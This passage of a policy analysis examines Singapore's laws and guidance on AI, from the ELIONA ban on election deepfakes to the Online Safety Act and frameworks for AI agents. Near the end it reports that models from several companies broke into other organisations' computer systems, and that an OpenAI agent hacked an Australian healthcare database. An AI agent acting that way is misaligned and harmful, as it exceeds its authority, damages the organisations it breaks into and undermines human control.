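If the Returning Officer reasonably believes that someone has committed the offence, he or she can issue a corrective direction, a written order to remove the content, block access to it in Singapore or stop its spread. The officer can send it to a candidate, a party, someone else connected with the offence, or a company that provides social media, messaging or internet access. Each direction specifies its own deadline, and Teo expected recipients to respond within hours.

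| Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Publishing a banned depiction | S$1,000 fine, 12 months in prison, or both |
| Disobeying a corrective direction (social media service) | S$1 million fine |
| Disobeying a corrective direction (anyone else) | S$1,000 fine, 12 months in prison, or both |
| Knowingly making a false declaration (candidate) | S$2,000 fine; the candidate also becomes ineligible for election and may lose a seat already won |

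No court has to approve a direction beforehand. A recipient who thinks the officer made a mistake can send evidence and, if that fails, apply for judicial review. The official campaign lasts about nine days, so a genuine clip could easily stay offline for most of it. The penalty for a false declaration is therefore an important safeguard against abuse, though it deters only candidates who expect to be caught.

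He doubted that a maximum penalty of S$1 million would compel companies like Meta and TikTok to comply. Teo answered that the amount matched other Singapore laws on online content and that a penalty would also hurt a platform's reputation. The comparison with other laws explains the choice of S$1 million but does not show that it is high enough.

### What MPs questioned

Some countries have gone further, including South Korea, which bans campaign videos with AI-generated content for 90 days before an election. Its election commission had removed 388 deepfakes. Singapore's government considered temporarily banning all political deepfakes during elections but decided this was unnecessary. Teo saw nothing inherently wrong with using AI to improve the background of a campaign image, for example. She objected to content that misrepresented a candidate's words or actions.

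Nair and another MP, Zhulkarnain Abdul Rahim, asked why the ban covered only candidates. A fake video could show a popular entertainer endorsing someone. Teo replied that the government would have to decide how influential a person must be before the law protected them, and that people can become prominent during a campaign. This is not a very good reply, because the law could cover realistic election fakes of any real person without measuring influence, as it already does for candidates. In July 2025, Teo's examples of what had gone wrong in other countries included manipulated videos in which Bollywood stars appeared to criticise the Indian government and endorse rival parties. ELIONA would not cover those videos unless the stars were candidates.

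Teo had a better answer on content that misrepresents a candidate indirectly, such as an AI-generated podcast about the candidate's past. She argued that people tend to be sceptical of second-hand talk but are more likely to accept what they seem to see and hear for themselves.

He and the MP Yip Hon Weng thought that the period was too short, since deception can begin well before an election. Teo objected that a ban cannot start a fixed number of days before Polling Day, because the date is unknown until the writ is issued, so Singapore could not simply copy South Korea's 90-day ban. She planned a code of practice for social media services to cover the rest of the time. A permanent ban on fabricated depictions of sitting MPs would avoid the problem of the unknown date, but it would restrict political content all year round.

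The exemption for news agencies worried He because many readers see only a headline and an image. An outlet that reproduced a fake to report on it might spread it further, and she asked what would hold the outlet accountable. Teo compared such reports with news about scams, which often shows the fraudulent message so that people can recognise it. The comparison is fair when the outlet exposes the fake, but the exemption applies to any election news from an authorised agency, whether or not the agency tells readers that the clip is false. Teo mentioned the agencies' duty to report fairly and accurately, but did not explain what would happen if one of them mistook a fake for genuine content.

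Yip and others asked for assurance that officials would be impartial. Their concern is understandable because the prime minister appoints the Returning Officer, according to *Singapore Parliamentary Elections, 3 May 2025*, a country report by International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy. Teo responded that the law applies the same period and criteria to every candidate, and that officials do not have to judge whether a fake helps or hurts anyone. She also promised that the public would hear about corrective directions. These protections are useful, but officials still have to judge how realistic a video is and when to act without a declaration.

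Teo said that most memes show caricatures that a reasonable person can tell from fact. She also expected the ban not to cover cartoons, beauty filters and ordinary campaign posters. Deadpan parody that looks real is a harder case, because the ban applies even if a fake convinces only some people. A satirist could therefore break the law with a joke that most viewers understood.

### The election of 3 May 2025

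The number of AI-made political videos on TikTok rose as soon as the election began. The Singapore broadcaster CNA counted 73 from 15 to 19 April, compared with 64 in the whole month before, according to The Week's *Surge in AI-generated political videos ahead of Singapore general elections* (2025). The daily rate was about seven times higher, although the start of an election presumably increases political videos of every kind.

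Some of the 73 videos were obvious jokes that put politicians in football uniforms, imperial robes or a Wonder Woman costume. *Media and Internet Use During General Election 2025* (Soon, Pang and Quek, 2026) describes the most prominent one, which combined an image of Prime Minister Lawrence Wong with a synthetic Thai voiceover and a caption about the dissolution of Parliament. The caption was true, and the video looks more like news than election advertising. CNA's count therefore measures how much people used AI, not how many videos broke the law. A video was illegal only if it realistically but falsely depicted what someone said or did, promoted or damaged someone's electoral chances, and showed a person whose name was already on the public list.

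Soon and colleagues surveyed 2,071 voters online for the Institute of Policy Studies between 5 and 20 May. They found that 64.3% had rarely or never encountered AI-manipulated content during the election, while 35.8% had encountered it at least sometimes. They suggest that there may have been little abuse, that ELIONA may have deterred it, or that voters may not have recognised fakes. Most of the videos also circulated on TikTok, which many voters do not use.

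The survey results do not show which explanation is right. Respondents could report only what they had noticed, and the most dangerous fakes are the ones people miss. About half the respondents were confident they could identify AI-manipulated content, but the researchers cite an earlier experiment in which participants greatly overestimated this ability. The question also covered all AI-manipulated content, including lawful jokes. Deterrence is especially hard to test because the previous general election, in 2020, came before generative AI was widely available.

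The best-supported explanation is that there was little abuse. Teo said in July that there had been no surge in malicious synthetic content and that people had mostly used AI for entertainment, which fits the obvious jokes among the videos CNA found. But CNA's count covered only one platform for five days, and Teo was assessing the results of her own law.

Officials issued corrective directions during the campaign, but the known ones did not concern deepfakes. The home affairs ministry (MHA, 2025) and the Elections Department announced on 25 April that IMDA had ordered Meta to block several Facebook posts by foreigners. In one, the treasurer of the Malaysian party PAS had expressed support for a candidate. ELIONA was still relevant because it extended corrective directions to the existing ban on election advertising by foreigners, as the explanatory statement in the Parliament of Singapore's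 *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024) shows.

There appears to be no public record of a direction against a fabricated depiction of a candidate. The government had promised to tell the public about directions, so there were probably none. Police figures cannot confirm this, because MHA's *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures* (2026) states that the police do not track reports of such content or enforcement against it.

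Several known fakes appeared before the ban began. Siew (2025), in *Will deepfakes impact Singapore's GE2025 election?*, describes a video of Lee Kuan Yew, the late founding prime minister, climbing out of his grave, and another of the opposition leader Chee Soon Juan squaring up to Wong. In mid-April, Halimah Yacob, president from 2017 to 2023, filed a police report about a deepfake in which she appeared to criticise the government. According to Malay Mail (2025), she found it "scary" that someone was using AI to influence voters, and declined to share the video to avoid spreading it.

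International IDEA counts the Halimah video as a breach of the 2024 rules, but this seems to be a mistake. Under the Act, a candidate is someone who is on the Elections Department's public list or, after nominations, has been nominated. Halimah was neither. The timing is also wrong, since the South China Morning Post's *Singapore ex-president Halimah Yacob files police report over anti-government deepfake video* described the election as still to come when it reported her complaint. Any repost after the writ would have fallen within the election period, but the video would still not have depicted a candidate. It may have broken other laws. The video matched a case that Nair and Zhulkarnain had raised about ELIONA six months earlier, in which a fake depicts a well-known person who is not standing for election but whose opinion might sway voters.

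## Other binding laws and the debate over high-risk AI, 2025–2026

A public figure in Halimah's position has to rely on laws unrelated to elections. Singapore has several, none of them a general AI law. In October 2025, the opposition MP Andre Low asked how the government would regulate AI agents and whether it would seek new legal powers over them. MDDI (2025) began its reply with a list of statutes, which apply to AI because they address a kind of harm regardless of how someone causes it.

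### Existing statutes

The Personal Data Protection Act requires companies to protect the personal data they hold. In October 2026 Tan Kiat How, by then a senior minister of state at MDDI, told Parliament that an employee of the food company Bee Cheng Hiang had used an AI-generated script to send emails. The script exposed the email addresses of more than 95,000 customers, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026). Tan was warning employers about staff who use AI tools on their own initiative, and he did not mention any penalty. The company's duty to protect the addresses would have been the same if a person had written the script.

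POFMA lets the government correct AI-generated falsehoods that are against the public interest, as MDDI (2026) told the MP Choo Pei Ling in March. A clear example would be a fabricated clip of a minister announcing that a bank had run out of money. If the clip were part of a hostile information campaign, the government could also use the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act to stop people in Singapore from seeing it.

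In 2023, He Ting Ru asked what would protect people from voice-cloning scams. The Online Criminal Harms Act is now part of the answer. MDDI (2026) said the Act enables the police to prevent and disrupt scams that use AI.

Under the Broadcasting Act, IMDA can order online services to block access from Singapore to "egregious" content, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. This power covers the images but not the tool that makes them. In February 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot Grok, the MP Cai Yinzhou asked whether IMDA would require content filters and digital watermarks for high-risk AI tools. MDDI (2026) did not commit to this, replying that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing and that it would update its policies as they matured.

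The Workplace Fairness Act is the weakest entry on the list. It requires fair, merit-based hiring, so an employer whose software marks down older applicants could not blame the software. In October 2025 MDDI named it among the laws that already covered AI risks, but in July 2026 the ministry still called it "upcoming", so applicants rejected by a biased system could not yet rely on it.

Choo had asked specifically about deepfake campaigns. In reply, MDDI named four sets of laws, its detection tools, a research centre and public education. It did not mention the code of practice on manipulated content, which Teo had promised for 2025 to deal with deepfakes outside elections. IMDA may still have issued the code, but it would be odd for MDDI to leave it out if it was already in force.

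### The Online Safety Act

The most important new law since ELIONA is the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, which Parliament passed on 5 November 2025, according to Little Big Red Dot's *Online Safety Commission Starts On 29 June*. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development and Information issued Online Safety (Relief and Accountability)* records that most of the Act came into force on 29 June 2026. A new Online Safety Commission opened the same day to take reports from victims.

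The Act is meant to help people like Renae Cheng, a content creator. AsiaOne's *Online Safety Commission offers hope, but victims want process simplified* (2026) describes how she spent two years dealing with AI-generated TikTok videos in which a stranger kisses and gropes her. The harasser who made them lives abroad and also sent her rape and death threats. ELIONA could not help her because she was not an election candidate, and POFMA is for falsehoods that affect the public interest.

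A victim can now take such a case to the commission, which supports the Commissioner of Online Safety, Francis Ng. *New Online Safety Commission opens its doors to help victims* (Lee and Koh, 2026) reports that the commission can legally require platforms and online group administrators to remove harmful content. It can also direct a platform to restrict an account. These powers are useful in a case like Cheng's because a platform operating in Singapore is easier to compel than a harasser living abroad.

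The Act also created statutory torts, which are civil wrongs defined by Parliament that a victim can sue over. According to the Ministry of Law's *Online Safety Commission and Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025* (2026), the new measures place responsibilities on people who post harmful content or run online spaces, and on companies that operate platforms. A victim who cannot find the person who posted a video may therefore still be able to sue one of the others.

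However, the commission does not yet handle all 13 categories of harm that Mothership's *S'pore's online harms agency to start on Jun. 29* (2026) counts in the Act. It started with five: harassment, doxxing (publishing someone's personal details), stalking, intimate image abuse and image-based child abuse. The other eight will follow in stages, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026*.

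None of the first five is specifically about deepfakes. Cheng's videos could plausibly count as sexual harassment or intimate image abuse. But a fabricated clip of a shopkeeper insulting a customer's religion would not be sexual, and a single clip may not amount to harassment or stalking, so the shopkeeper might have to wait for a later stage.

The commission received more than 500 reports in its first two months, mostly about doxxing and harassment, and over 90% of those it referred to platforms were resolved (Sardar, 2026, *Online Safety Commission received over 500 reports in first two months*). The figures do not separate AI-made material from the rest, so it is unclear how many reports involved deepfakes.

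### What the laws leave out

Most of these laws apply after a person has posted or done something harmful. They fit less well when an AI system causes harm that nobody intended. A language model's output depends partly on chance, so it can seriously harm a user even when the company has taken reasonable precautions. In May 2026 Cai asked whether the government was considering strict liability for such harm. This would make the company pay even if it had not been careless.

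MDDI (2026) replied that courts could apply existing principles of tort and contract. That may not help Cai's victim, because a negligence claim generally fails if the defendant took reasonable care. The ministry seems to have recognised the problem, as it shared his concerns and promised to consult lawyers, academics and industry on whether there were "any accountability gaps".

Singapore also has little law on how companies design and run their systems, so what He Ting Ru called design harm remains largely uncovered. In 2026, MPs asked about compulsory watermarks, compulsory disclosure for sensitive uses such as health care, and human oversight of automated decisions. MDDI named no existing law that requires these things in its replies.

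### Guidance for AI agents and for banks

The government again chose guidance for AI agents, releasing the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January. Under the framework, companies should not let an agent take a high-stakes or irreversible action without human review, as MDDI (2026) explained to the opposition MP Sylvia Lim. They should identify the points where an agent must stop for approval. They should also tell users at the outset that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and which data it can access.

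Suppose a travel company has an AI agent that can search for flights, hold seats and pay for tickets. The agent can search and hold seats unattended, because searching is harmless and an airline will release a held seat. Buying a non-refundable ticket is irreversible, so under the framework the company should have a person check the booking before the agent pays.

This advice is firmer than the Model Framework's matrix, but the company still decides what counts as high stakes. Human approval also depends on the reviewer's attention, and a clerk who has to approve hundreds of bookings a day will probably approve a wrong one. The framework is voluntary, so a company that skips the check breaks no law unless the agent's action itself breaches one.

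On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on managing AI risk. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Benicia Tan, 2026) reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Boards and senior managers have to oversee AI risks and make clear who is accountable for them. Institutions remain accountable for the risks of AI they get from other companies.

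MAS consulted on the guidelines from November 2025 to January 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and the parts on controls over an AI system's life cycle apply from October 2028. MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need additional guidance.

These guidelines are not law either. Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach* explains that breaching a MAS guideline is not a criminal offence and does not lead to civil penalties. But MAS may consider a breach when it assesses an institution's risk, and may require the institution to fix the shortcomings. The word "voluntary" is therefore rather misleading for banks, which have to explain themselves to MAS if they ignore its guidelines, whereas a retailer can ignore the Model Framework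 without any regulator noticing.

In July 2026, MDDI said that sector guidelines might not require compliance at first but would give regulators useful feedback for future policies. This is a reasonable way to learn, and probably better than relying on volunteers, because a supervisor can ask every bank what went wrong.

### When guidance should become law

Lim had also asked what would trigger a change from a voluntary framework to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI replied, without naming a trigger, that the uses of agents and the appropriate safeguards were still evolving, and that it would monitor them with sector regulators and adjust the framework as necessary.

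Two weeks later, on 20 May 2026, Teo announced an update to the national AI strategy. In it, the government said it would "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective" and promised to assess whether Singapore needs AI legislation that applies across sectors. This was a partial shift from February 2024, when Denise Wong said officials were not looking at regulation. The government remained cautious, however, and defended its practice of testing ideas through voluntary frameworks first. The summary in MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) lists stronger governance, sector-specific risk management and better testing, but does not mention legislation.

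In July Alex Yeo, an MP from the ruling People's Action Party, quoted MDDI's phrase "necessary and effective" and asked which risk factors or thresholds would justify regulating a high-risk use of AI. MDDI replied that it considers how the technology is deployed, the nature of the harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm effectively. It said the government would act in time where existing measures were inadequate and it could design a suitable response, and cited ELIONA as an example.

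MDDI gave Yeo a fuller answer than Lim had received. The considerations are sensible, and they explain ELIONA quite well, because the harm was specific, the existing remedies were too slow or too narrow for a nine-day campaign, and officials could write a clear rule. But Yeo had asked for thresholds, and MDDI did not indicate how serious or how likely a harm has to be, or how it would decide that existing measures had failed. It also did not answer his other question, whether it would require meaningful human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people, such as decisions about jobs.

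The consideration about existing measures is especially hard to apply to voluntary guidance because companies do not have to report whether they follow it or how often their systems fail even when they do.

The ministry nevertheless relied on its July reply when answering later questions. In August, Cai asked whether high-consequence uses would face mandatory requirements and what standard of care applied to companies that deploy autonomous agents. MDDI (2026) described the agentic framework and referred him to its reply to Yeo. In September, Cassandra Lee asked what would lead the ministry to make disclosure compulsory, and MDDI (2026) repeated the same considerations.

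### Aviation, and the hack in Australia

Lee Li Ying (2026) reports in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* that Teo compared AI with civil aviation in a LinkedIn post on 17 September 2026. Teo wrote that thousands of standards and regulations keep passengers safe, from how companies build and service aircraft to how they manage airports, and that neither passengers nor crew would board without them. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she added.

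Aviation is a much stricter model than early cars, the comparison Teo used in the 2024 speech. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it, and airlines must report serious incidents. Recent events may have influenced Teo's choice of aviation. Since July, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems, and five days before Teo's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to slow down.

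Teo did not say when the similar set-ups would come or whether they would be compulsory. She wrote that the practical work had to begin now, and her Singapore examples were AI Verify, the model frameworks and the Singapore AI Safety Institute, which tests models for safety risks. But unlike an aircraft certificate, none of these is required before a company releases a system.

In June an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian healthcare database. Elysia Tan (2026), in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, calls this the first known case of AI hacking a government network. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and took weeks more to alert the Australian authorities. Several Singapore MPs filed questions about the breach, and Teo replied in writing on 6 October that no Singapore agency had received a report of a cyberattack by an unsupervised AI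 agent. She also said the government was studying stronger safeguards, which CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) linked to the growing autonomy of AI systems.

The next day the MP Alex Yam asked whether AI developers have to notify the Singapore authorities promptly of such incidents. Tan Kiat How did not name any such duty. He said that Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies that take responsibility and fix problems quickly, but that it could not wait for others to report that they were hacking it. He said organisations, especially those that run critical infrastructure, had to protect themselves.

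Tan was right that criminals who adapt public AI models will never report themselves, so Singapore needs good defences whatever the law requires of developers. But Yam had asked about developers like OpenAI, which knew about the breach before the victim did. A duty to report would have been useful in that case. Tan did say the government would keep reviewing its rules on incident reporting for possible updates.

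He also told Parliament that the government was reviewing how to adapt its frameworks to the greater autonomy of agents. MDDI had given Low the same answer, almost word for word, a year earlier. In the meantime the government had published the agentic framework and MAS had issued its guidelines, but it is difficult to tell from the outside whether the review of binding rules had advanced.

By November ministers were discussing a more specific measure, a national registry through which a business could check an agent's identity and what its owner had authorised it to do. Tin Pei Ling, who in 2023 had asked about a new body to regulate AI, proposed the registry. Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state at MDDI, supported the aims and described several projects already under way, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026). MAS is working with banks and AI firms on a system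 that checks an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through and records what the agent did. IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the internet's domain name system could identify agents. The government's technology agency is building an internal registry that links each public-sector agent to a responsible officer.

Lau did not commit to a national registry, but said the government would assess whether one might eventually be needed. "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us," she told Parliament, adding that there should always be someone behind an agent who is answerable for it. A registry would help identify that person or company, but it would not settle whether they must compensate a victim if they took reasonable care, the question Cai had asked in May.
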